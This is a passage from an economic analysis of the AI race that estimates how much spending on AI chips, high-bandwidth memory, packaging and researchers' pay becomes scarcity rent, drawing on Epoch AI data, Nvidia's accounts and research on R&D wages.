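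If packagers then expand to 3 million, memory becomes the limit. The price of a chip falls to $40,000, and memory makers collect the $30,000 above cost on each chip, or $75 billion in total. Packagers earn nothing beyond their costs. They would have been better off expanding a little less, which is one reason to be sceptical when the owner of a bottleneck promises to remove it quickly. A company at another stage gains when the bottleneck is removed, and Nvidia has indicated that it may help its suppliers pay for more capacity.

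Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that successive monopolists in a supply chain produce less, at a higher price, than a single company that owns the whole chain (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Suppose customers would take 100 units for free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price, and production costs nothing. A single monopolist would charge $50, sell 50 units and earn $2,500. If one monopolist sells to another, the first charges $50, the second resells at $75, and they sell only 25 units. Customers pay more, and the two companies together earn only $1,875. Long-term contracts that fix quantities as well as prices can avoid this.

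Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, to measure how concentrated each stage is. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and American regulators consider anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000 because one company makes all the machines. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, high-bandwidth memory, with three makers, scores 4,174, and cloud computing scores 1,410.

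Epoch AI finds that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19 to 15. Market concentration does not explain memory's large share, since it would give most of the money to the maker of lithography machines and relatively little to memory makers. The shift fits the idea that rent moves to the stage where supply is tightest, but some of it comes from chips having more memory. The B200 has 2.4 times as much as the H100, Nvidia's earlier accelerator.

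An upstream supplier can raise its price substantially when its part is a small share of the final product's price. Packaging a B200 costs about $1,100, so doubling that would add only 3 per cent to what the customer pays. Akimitsu concludes that losing access to such an input is a greater danger than paying more for it. That is true for the buyer of a finished chip, but the supplier can still make a great deal of money by collecting a few per cent of a very large market.

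### What long contracts change

A fixed-price contract gives the buyer the rent from a later shortage. If a lab has agreed to buy a million chips at $30,000 each and the market price rises to $50,000, the lab gains $20 billion that would otherwise have gone to the seller. If the price falls to $20,000, the lab loses $10 billion. In a shortage, the lab still has to pay the market price of $50,000 for any chip beyond the contract, so the race can be just as intense at the margin even though labs that signed early keep much of the rent.

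Nvidia's promises to customers held its prices down while its components became more expensive, so it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent, with the difference going to its suppliers. It has also signed multi-year agreements for memory. If these fix the price, they should protect Nvidia from later increases; otherwise they will guarantee only supply.

Prepayments can also increase supply. A memory maker may hesitate to build a plant that takes years to finish, because demand could collapse before it opens. A customer that pays in advance takes on part of that risk, and in return can ask for a lower price or an earlier place in the queue. The extra plant makes supply more elastic, which helps every buyer unless the customer has reserved all of the plant's output. The money can also come from outside the industry. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3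 Results*, Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion closed in June 2026.

### How far buyers have escaped

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each designer sells and converts them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Its figures for the third quarter of 2025 give the following shares, along with the price of one H100-equivalent on a recent chip from each designer.

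| Designer | Share of computing power sold | Recent chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61% | B300 | $17,000 |
| Google | 20% | TPU v7 | $5,000 |
| Amazon | 10% | Trainium2 | $5,900 |
| AMD | 5% | MI355X | $10,800 |

Huawei accounts for the remaining 3 per cent or so. At Epoch's prices, Nvidia received about 77 per cent of the money for 61 per cent of the computing power.

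The price gap overstates what a lab could save by switching. Epoch bases its TPU estimates on Broadcom's revenue, so $5,000 is roughly what Google pays Broadcom, and an outside customer must also pay Google's margin. H100-equivalents also leave out differences in software and networking, and the cost of rewriting programs for a different chip. AMD's price, a little over a third below Nvidia's, is the fairest comparison because AMD sells to anyone.

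Buyers had not been moving away from Nvidia either. Its share in the same data was 62 per cent in early 2024, although the early figures for Amazon are speculative. Google's share grew over that period and Amazon's shrank.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, about 2.5 times the figure for a year earlier. Epoch also finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend held, TPU shipments only kept pace with the market over that year, and Google's share of the computing power sold is still around a fifth.

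The share may rise in 2027. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom has secured enough supply to reach about $115 billion in AI chip revenue, while Nvidia expects to grow around 75 per cent over roughly the same period. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Its chief executive says that Google's newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's latest accelerator, though he has a commercial interest in the TPU.

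Labs that leave Nvidia still pay other suppliers' margins. TIKR (2026), an investment site, puts Broadcom's operating margin at 67.9 per cent across the whole company, not only AI chips, for the quarter that ended in July. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use the same kinds of advanced circuits, memory and packaging. A lab that switches to TPUs can escape much of Nvidia's monopoly margin, but it still has to compete for the same scarce components, and the companies that make them are in a stronger position when more designers are bidding.

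Competition has not yet made Nvidia visibly cautious. When an analyst asked in November whether it would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, Kress largely avoided the question. Nvidia plans new pricing next year to bring its margin back up.

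## Chips, memory and fabrication capacity: price against quantity

When buyers bid for a fixed number of chips, the chip maker's revenue rises but its production costs don't, so nearly all the extra money becomes profit. Nvidia's accounts give a rough test of whether this is happening, because its revenue more than tripled in two years. In the table below, the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from NVIDIA (2025), and those for 2026 come from Tom's Hardware and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold, and the cost column is calculated from revenue and gross margin.

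| Quarter ending in October | Revenue | Gross margin | Cost of goods sold | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | $8.9 billion | $21.9 billion |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | $15.2 billion | $36.0 billion |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $29.2 billion | $77.5 billion |

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in 2026, almost exactly what it had been two years earlier, because its costs and revenue both more than tripled. If it had earned its 2026 revenue by selling the same goods as in 2024, at the same cost of $8.9 billion, its margin would have risen to 92 per cent. Nvidia was therefore clearly not just charging more for the same chips. Some of the increase in costs reflects more expensive components, so it overstates the growth in output.

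In between, NVIDIA's reported adjusted gross margin dipped to 71.3 per cent for the year to January 2026, from 75.5 per cent the year before. About half of that fall came from a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip designed for China whose sale there American export controls had blocked.

In the latest quarter, Nvidia's revenue was $58.8 billion higher than a year earlier. Nvidia kept $41.5 billion of the increase, about 70%, as operating income. Another $14.0 billion covered the added cost of the goods it sold, and about $3.3 billion went to additional research, sales and administration.

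In the two-lab model with competing sellers, suppliers keep 1/(1+ε) of what buyers spend, where ε is the elasticity of supply. If they kept 70 per cent, the elasticity would be about 0.4, and doubling the spending would raise the price by 64 per cent and the quantity by only 22 per cent. But Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the quantity has grown far more, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking equipment, grew 2.1-fold over the latest year. If Nvidia's market share held steady, as it did through 2025, its customers paid about 16 per cent less for each unit of computing power than a year earlier.

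Most of the 70 cents is therefore a margin that Nvidia earns on a growing volume of sales. This resembles the earlier example of two competing chip makers, who kept half of the extra money while doubling their output at an unchanged price. In such a market, racing transfers a lot of money to the chip makers, but the labs also get many more chips.

### How much computing power the money bought

A new accelerator usually costs more than an old one but does far more work, so a chip's price is a poor measure of how much computation buyers get. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 flagship but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

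Epoch AI has estimated what buyers spent on 24 types of chip in each quarter, and how much computing power they got per dollar. Adding up the quarters gives these totals, with spending in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Computing power bought (2023 = 1) | Price per unit of computing power (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.8 | 0.81 |
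| 2025 | $196 billion | 11.9 | 0.42 |

Spending rose fivefold and computing power almost twelvefold, so the price of a unit of computing power fell by more than half. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the true figure for a typical chip could be higher or lower than the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Even an error of that size would not mean that supply was fixed.

A better objection is that a falling price could hide a shortage, because technology makes computation cheaper even when the factories are full. Epoch finds that performance per dollar has roughly doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which lowers the price of computing power by about 24 per cent a year. To see how supply responds, we need to look at cases in which the technology changed little, or adjust for its progress.

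Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 890,000 H100s in 2023 and 2.67 million in 2024, including a later version called the H200. The average price slipped from $30,000 to $28,000, so total spending nearly tripled. If supply had stayed at its 2023 level, the same spending would have driven the price above $80,000. The prices are Epoch's estimates of a typical sale, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that most of the extra money bought more chips.

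During the rush for chips after the release of ChatGPT, from early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar improved by only 6 per cent a year instead of the usual 32. If scarcity caused the entire shortfall, it raised the price of computing power by about 25 per cent a year relative to its usual trend, or 31 per cent over the five quarters. The amount of computing power sold per quarter rose 7.6-fold over the same period.

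For changes this large, dividing the logarithm of the quantity ratio by the logarithm of the price ratio gives the elasticity:

ε = ln(7.6) / ln(1.31) ≈ 7.5

With an elasticity that high, suppliers in the competitive model would keep only about 12 per cent of spending as rent. That share is probably too low, because the elasticity estimate starts from a small base. Buyers spent less than $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, so manufacturers could make more without building much new capacity. Supply gets harder to expand as the industry grows. Epoch AI found that computing power sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

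Supply looks somewhat tighter in the latest year. If the price of computing power fell by 16 per cent when technology would normally have lowered it by 24 per cent, it ended the year about 10 per cent above trend. This is weak evidence, because a small error in either rate would erase the difference.

Purchase prices can also understate a shortage when the seller rations its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs were sold out. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that a year later Kress told investors new American export controls should do little harm because demand far exceeded supply. If one customer drops out, Nvidia can sell the chips to the next in line. While there is a queue, some buyers would pay more than Nvidia charges. Hourly rents for older chips would measure scarcity better, since customers who can't get new chips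 can bid for old ones. Epoch's price series leaves out rents and uses the same price in every quarter for most chips, so it could miss a temporary spike.

### Which stages can expand

The three main inputs to an accelerator are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and the logic dies that do its calculations. The share of world capacity that already goes into AI differs greatly among them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and over 90 per cent of its capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process TSMC uses for these chips, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced logic production.

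This matters because AI chip designers can take capacity from other customers only if there are other customers. The earlier formula for the elasticity of supply to one group of buyers, ε/s + η·(1 − s)/s, gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that total production can't grow at all (ε = 0), and that other customers buy 1 per cent less when the price rises by 1 per cent (η = 1):

| Input | Share used by the four designers (s) | Elasticity of supply to them |
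|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 12% | 7.3 |
| HBM and packaging | 90% | 0.11 |

The four designers can outbid phone makers and others for existing logic production, but they have hardly anyone left to outbid for memory and packaging. They can get much more of those two only if somebody builds new plants.

Micron, one of the three makers of HBM, put the whole HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that the four designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. These figures suggest that the designers' share of the market rose from about two thirds in 2024 to about nine tenths in 2025.

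### An elasticity for packaging

Of the inputs, packaging has the best data for estimating ε. Epoch puts TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. If we take the midpoint of each range and assume steady growth in between, average monthly capacity was 26,000 wafers in 2024 and 53,750 in 2025, so quantity grew about 2.07-fold.

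To find the change in price, we need to know how much the designers spent on packaging. Epoch AI estimates that their spending on all components rose 2.36-fold, from about $22 billion to $52 billion. Packaging's share of that spending fell between early 2024 and late 2025. If we assume instead that the share stayed the same, spending on packaging also rose 2.36-fold. This assumption gives the largest plausible increase in price.

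A 2.36-fold rise in spending on a 2.07-fold rise in quantity means that the price rose by about 14 per cent. So

ε = ln(2.07) / ln(1.14) ≈ 5.4

If packaging's share was instead 19 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, the price fell by about 10 per cent while the quantity doubled. In that case, supply expanded so easily that the formula doesn't give a meaningful elasticity. The estimate falls to 2.7 if capacity grew at the slowest rate Epoch's ranges allow. An elasticity of about 3 is therefore a cautious estimate for packaging supply over a year. At that elasticity, suppliers would keep about a quarter of spending as scarcity rent.

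This is more striking because packaging was in short supply for much of the period. Epoch AI identifies it as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC seems to have responded mostly by building more capacity and making customers wait, not by charging as much as they would pay. So the estimate reflects how much TSMC expanded at the prices it chose. It may also include savings from experience, which would have lowered prices anyway. If TSMC had charged as much as it could during every shortage, ε would have been lower.

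Over a few months, supply is much less elastic. Factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. A lab that offers twice the price today can move ahead of other buyers, but it can do very little to increase the total number of chips delivered this quarter.

Capacity is still growing. Hardwareluxx reports that Nvidia has agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is supporting further investment at SPIL, another packager. Kinsus is to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's substrates, the boards on which the chips sit, to more than 3.5 times its current size. Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65 per cent in a single quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips. Google must have ordered those chips well in advance, so the increase shows how quickly planned production can grow but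 doesn't tell us how quickly the industry can respond to unexpected demand.

### Memory and the change in 2026

Memory is the most expensive part of a modern accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Nvidia's B200 costs about $2,900, out of a total production cost of $6,400, assuming a price of $14 to $17 per gigabyte. The logic dies account for less than 15 per cent of the total. Another $1,000, roughly, covers packages that fail their tests, because the memory and logic inside them can't be recovered.

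The designers' spending on HBM rose about 2.7-fold in 2025. New computing capacity also grew about 2.7-fold that year, according to Epoch AI, so HBM cost about as much per unit of computing power as in 2024. The designers' spending on all other components only doubled, from $10 billion to $20 billion, so those components became about a quarter cheaper per unit of computing power.

This could mean that memory became scarcer, or that each unit of computing power needed more of it. By Epoch's figures, the B200 has 2.4 times the memory of the H100 and around 2.5 times the computing power, so the ratio barely changed between those two chips. The price per gigabyte may therefore have been fairly steady in 2025, although other chips have different ratios and the average could have moved either way. These figures show no sign that the HBM price doubled or tripled.

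By the end of that year, however, the shortage was severe. In December 2025, a Micron executive vice president called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Epoch says HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production at that point. Kress had warned in November that input costs were rising, and said that Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies, according to The Motley Fool (2025).

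Nvidia's gross margin barely changed over the first three quarters of its 2027 fiscal year. NVIDIA (2026) reported 74.9 and 75.0 per cent for the first two quarters, and the third was 74.8 per cent. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the quarter ending in January 2027, while it honours old orders at the agreed prices. This forecast is the first clear sign that component suppliers are taking money from Nvidia itself.

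The margin forecast implies that costs will rise from 25.2 to about 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue, an increase of 13 per cent. If memory makes up 45 per cent of costs, as in the B200, and nothing else changes, memory prices would have to rise by about 29 per cent to cause this increase. The actual rise in memory prices could be smaller, because Nvidia is also paying to bring its new Vera Rubin systems into production, or larger, if long-term contracts shielded Nvidia from part of it.

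Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent in the following fiscal year, after raising its own prices. That means it expects to pass on some of the increase in its input costs, but not enough to return to 75 per cent. At its forecast revenue of roughly $740 billion, the gap of 2.3 percentage points is about $17 billion a year. Part of that covers the real costs of making more advanced components, and the rest is rent that has moved from Nvidia to its suppliers.

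### What Nvidia has ordered in advance

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that multi-year memory agreements account for most of the latest increase. The commitments equaled about six quarters of Nvidia's production costs in April, at the rate it was then spending, and more than thirteen by October.

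These orders suggest that Nvidia has already contracted for most of what it plans to sell in the coming year, which limits the room for surprises. Its revenue for the four quarters of fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, if the last quarter matches its forecast. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 February 2027. A gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent would then imply production costs of around $204 billion, and its supply commitments for that year are $203 billion. The match is partly a coincidence, since Nvidia may store some of what it buys and has costs other than components.

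If another lab suddenly decided to double its spending in 2027, much of the year's production would already be reserved. But supply would not be completely fixed. Nvidia recently raised its growth forecast for the year from 70 to 75 per cent, an increase worth about $21 billion in revenue, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity.

Like prepayments, the commitments can lead memory makers to build new plants, or they can only move Nvidia ahead of other buyers of the same memory. The totals don't distinguish between these effects. The difference matters for long-run elasticity because $92 billion of the commitments fall in fiscal 2029, by which time new plants could be producing.

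### Race or ordinary demand

Everything described so far could have happened without a race. In the two-lab model, the price was a + V/(2X), where a is what a chip earns from customers. More useful AI products therefore raise the price and the sellers' rent, as does a larger prize V.

When Nvidia announced its results in August 2026, Jensen Huang said that AI was now doing useful work and that "compute is revenue". According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, Nvidia's sales for government-backed AI projects more than tripled in the year to October. Over that year, its sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about $25 billion, and its sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises grew by about $31 billion.

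These categories group chips by who buys them, but a smaller cloud company may rent all of its chips to a leading lab. Nvidia has provided $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. So we can't tell from the fast growth outside the largest cloud companies how much of the demand comes from the race.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About two thirds of Anthropic's spending goes to training, research and internal use. If all three labs divide their computing power in the same way, these activities used about a sixth of the world's total.

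That share is probably rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI therefore started the year with about 7 per cent of the total but received about 12 per cent of the computing power added that year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

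At the other extreme, one could count every large technology company as a participant. Google and Meta train leading models, and Amazon and Microsoft supply the labs they have invested in. These four companies and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

The choice greatly affects how much of the chip price we can attribute to racing. If the racers, who buy a share s of all chips, left the market, the price would fall to (1 − s)^(1/(ε+η)) times its old level, at which the remaining buyers would want everything that sellers offered. The table again assumes that η is 1. It also treats chip makers as price-takers, so it leaves out any change in Nvidia's margin.

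| Who counts as racing | Share of chips | Fall in price if output is fixed | Fall in price if ε is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 17% | 17% | 5% |
| Everything those three labs do | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| All chips owned by Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | 71% | 27% |

An ε of 3 is the cautious estimate for packaging over a year. If it also applies to finished chips, research at the three labs adds only about 5 per cent to chip prices. Ordinary demand would explain nearly all of the rest. The race has a large effect on prices only if we define it broadly or look at a period too short for factories to respond.

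Research and customer use are also becoming harder to separate. Labs now run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, for both paying customers and their own researchers. Epoch finds that coding agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. It also estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general. Better chips for agents therefore increase both what a lab can earn and how much research it can do.

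Customer revenue may also be part of the prize. A lab that builds the best model can expect to win customers from its rivals, so some of the chips it buys to serve those customers are a result of competing successfully. If we count all of that revenue as ordinary demand, we understate V and overstate a.

Counting all research as racing is the opposite mistake. A lab with no rivals would still train new models, though perhaps more slowly, because better models would bring in more customers. To measure the effect of the race, we would need to know how much less Anthropic or OpenAI would spend on research if the other stopped competing. Their accounts show only what they spend while competing, and there is no comparable lab without rivals.

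## Researchers' pay and the supply of research talent

TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, while no lab could have doubled the number of people who know how to lead a very large training run. Researchers' time is therefore probably the input most likely to rise more in price than in quantity because of racing.

### When governments spent more on research

Economists first studied this problem in government spending on research and development (R&D). Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most R&D spending goes on the pay of research workers, whose supply is quite inelastic. He compared American federal R&D spending with wages in the Current Population Survey, the government's household survey of jobs and earnings. Scientists' pay rose when federal spending rose, especially in fields close to defence. Mining,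 civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such increase, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the research. That makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising for some reason unrelated to federal spending.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reports that federal R&D spending as a fraction of GDP rose by 11 per cent between 1980 and 1984. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. If total spending on physicists also rose by 11 per cent, employers got only about 4.5 per cent more of their work, which implies an elasticity of supply of about 0.7. The same calculation for aeronautical engineers gives 1.1. Both figures are rough. They are too high if private employers increased their spending by less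 than the government did, and too low if the defence money went mostly to these two fields.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Taken literally, this means that 23 to 33 cents of each extra dollar went into higher pay and the rest bought more research. The supply elasticity for research as a whole would then be between 2 and 3.3, a range that includes the cautious estimate of 3 for chip packaging.

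Companies that received no federal money also had to pay their scientists more. Goolsbee argued that government funding crowds out private invention in this way. Similarly, when labs in an AI race bid up researchers' pay, universities and drug companies that want the same people have to pay more or go without.

For Romer, growth depends on how many researchers are at work and not on what they cost, so a subsidy that only raises wages achieves nothing. He considers three replies on behalf of subsidies:

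- Research also uses equipment, which may be in elastic supply. Romer answers that a subsidy for equipment alone would be much cheaper, since equipment was only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending.
- The government might move scientists to better projects. He notes that even supporters of the subsidies hesitate to claim this.
- Higher pay might attract more people into science over time. This is the reply he takes most seriously, and he spends most of the paper doubting that American universities would let it happen.

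One of his reasons was that students didn't know what scientists earned. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information and got no salary figures from any, while seven of ten business schools sent theirs without a second request. That obstacle has largely disappeared in AI, where newspapers report researchers' pay almost weekly. Another reason was that universities have a fixed teaching staff and can discourage students from popular subjects by grading harshly. In the advanced mathematics courses he examined, 54 per cent of students got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English.

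Sudden increases in research money are also disruptive. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, between 1998 and 2003, then held it roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found that the surge and the slowdown created serious adjustment problems and did little for young scientists' careers. When an agency offers more and larger grants, researchers apply for more of them and do more research. When it cuts back, they submit even more applications because each is less likely to succeed. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising spending smoothly towards a target share of GDP.

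Their study doesn't settle how much of the money went into wages, but it suggests that a given sum buys more research if it arrives gradually. AI labs, by contrast, have been increasing their spending several-fold a year.

### What AI researchers earn

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, already listed talent alongside data and computing power as an input in limited supply. Pay has since risen a long way. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described by Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*. That comes to about $6 billion. The average was 34 times what 18 other technology companies had paid in the year before they went public, and seven times what Google paid in 2003, after adjusting for inflation. (OpenAI hires cleaners and guards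 through contractors, which probably raises its average.)

Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of stock-based pay for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Those totals exclude its restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees who stay, mostly over four years. Accounting rules let Anthropic wait until its stock-market listing to record them as an expense. At the end of June, it had $26.8 billion of stock-based pay still to record.

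Base salaries are much lower. American employers must report them when they sponsor a foreign worker for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled staff. OpenAI paid research scientists base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 and software engineers $170,000 to $490,000, according to Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*. Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore, filings show* gives a range of $133,952 to $1.38 million for Anthropic's broadest technical job title. A year earlier, the highest figure in a smaller set of Anthropic's filings was $690,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. The top reported salary doubled, but only two of the roughly 80 recent roles paid more than $1 million, so the increase is weak evidence about typical pay.

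Press reports in 2025 put Meta's largest offers to researchers at up to $300 million over four years, but Meta disputed the reports. Offers are also weaker evidence of what researchers earn than actual payments are, since the amount paid may depend on share prices, performance targets and whether the researcher stays.

The most detailed account of Chinese pay is 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article on the financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on interviews with recruiters and researchers. It describes these tiers, converted here at 7.2 yuan to the dollar:

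| Group | Annual package | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of model teams | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) | A few per company |
| Other well-known researchers | Over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan or more ($700,000) | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan ($280,000 to $420,000) | The largest group |

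ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite pay lower, at around 20 million yuan, but describes packages of 10 million yuan as routine for specialists with three to five years' experience at the leading labs. Both accounts rely on recruiters, who have an interest in high pay, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

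One job offer can raise the pay of many other researchers. ChinaTechNews reports that in late 2025 a large company offered engineers at leading start-ups triple their pay, and that the start-ups then had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep their staff. Those raises went to people who were already doing the job. A lab that hires one more researcher for $5 million may therefore spend much more than that if her new colleagues ask for raises.

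### Why a few people earn so much

The head of a Chinese model team may earn 50 times as much as an ordinary researcher at the same company. She is probably not 50 times as able, but small differences in ability are worth a lot when they affect the use of expensive equipment.

Suppose a researcher's decisions make a lab's computing power 1 per cent more productive than the next-best person's would. That improvement is worth $1 million a year if she directs $100 million of compute a year, and $120 million if she directs $12 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. On these estimates, a 1 per cent improvement became almost five times as valuable in a year, even if the researcher making it was no more skilled than before.

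Avoiding mistakes is worth as much as finding improvements. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, and occasionally more than 100 million. According to the same Chinese article, the loss from training in the wrong direction far exceeds several researchers' salaries. If a $500 million training run has a 10 per cent chance of failing and an experienced leader can halve that chance, she saves $25 million on average.

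The most a lab would pay a researcher is what she is worth to it, but her actual pay depends on the next-highest bidder. Suppose one lab has $12 billion of research compute and its only serious rival has $5 billion, so that she is worth $120 million to the first and $50 million to the second. The larger lab can hire her for a little over $50 million and keep most of the gain. If the rival then doubles its compute to $10 billion, her pay doubles to about $100 million, although she does the same job for the same employer. A lab that also wants to keep her away from its rival will bid even more.

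A $300 million package over four years costs $75 million a year. A lab that spends $7.5 billion a year on research compute would recover that if the researcher improved its results by 1 per cent, so very large offers can be rational. But nobody can measure in advance whether a researcher will improve results by 1 per cent or not at all. Labs have to guess, and the one that overestimates her most will tend to make the highest offer. Part of what star researchers are paid may come from these overestimates.

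The calculation also assumes that a lab can keep a researcher's knowledge to itself. Researchers call the many choices behind a model, such as its size and data mixture, a recipe. Recipes spread as people change jobs, and 华尔街见闻 describes candidates explaining their team's methods to a competitor during the interview. A lab should pay less for a recipe that its rivals will have in six months, though in a fast race a six-month lead may still be valuable.

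### How much of the pay is rent

A researcher's reservation wage is the least pay for which she would take the job, and anything above it is rent. The size of the rent depends on whether we consider one lab or all of them together. Suppose she would work for a university or a bank for $600,000, but a rival lab offers $10 million, so her employer pays $10.5 million. For her employer, only $500,000 is rent, because it had to match the rival's $10 million to hire her. For the labs together, $9.9 million is rent, because she would have worked in AI for $600,000 if none of them had bid more. The $9.9 million figure is the right one for working out what a race costs and who receives the money.

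Some high pay is a return on past training. Romer estimated that a degree from a specialist science college cost over $100,000 and that a doctorate then meant four to eight years of lost earnings. If a researcher gives up $150,000 a year for six years, her education costs about $1 million. To recover that at 8 per cent interest over a 20-year career, she needs about $100,000 a year in extra pay. This could explain much of the gap between an ordinary researcher's salary and other graduates' pay, but almost none of a $10 million package.

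Risk explains more of researchers' pay, especially for early employees. Anthropic's staff held options with paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Options granted by the end of 2023 let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents, and the shares listed at $83, about 160 times as much. Those employees had joined a small company that could easily have failed.

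The gains also reached people without scarce research skills. In 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job managing calendars and expense claims, with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and equity as a major part of the package. The head of a marketplace for private shares told reporters that early junior employees should end up richer than senior people who joined just before the listing, which would mean that the gains depend on joining date as well as talent.

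Most of the $119 billion is therefore an investment gain at other shareholders' expense, rather than what the labs had to bid for staff. Stock pay valued on the day of the award is a better measure of the bidding, and for Anthropic that was $1.2 billion in 2025. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that awards averaged $44 million per employee at the listing price, but this figure also includes investment gains and doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options.

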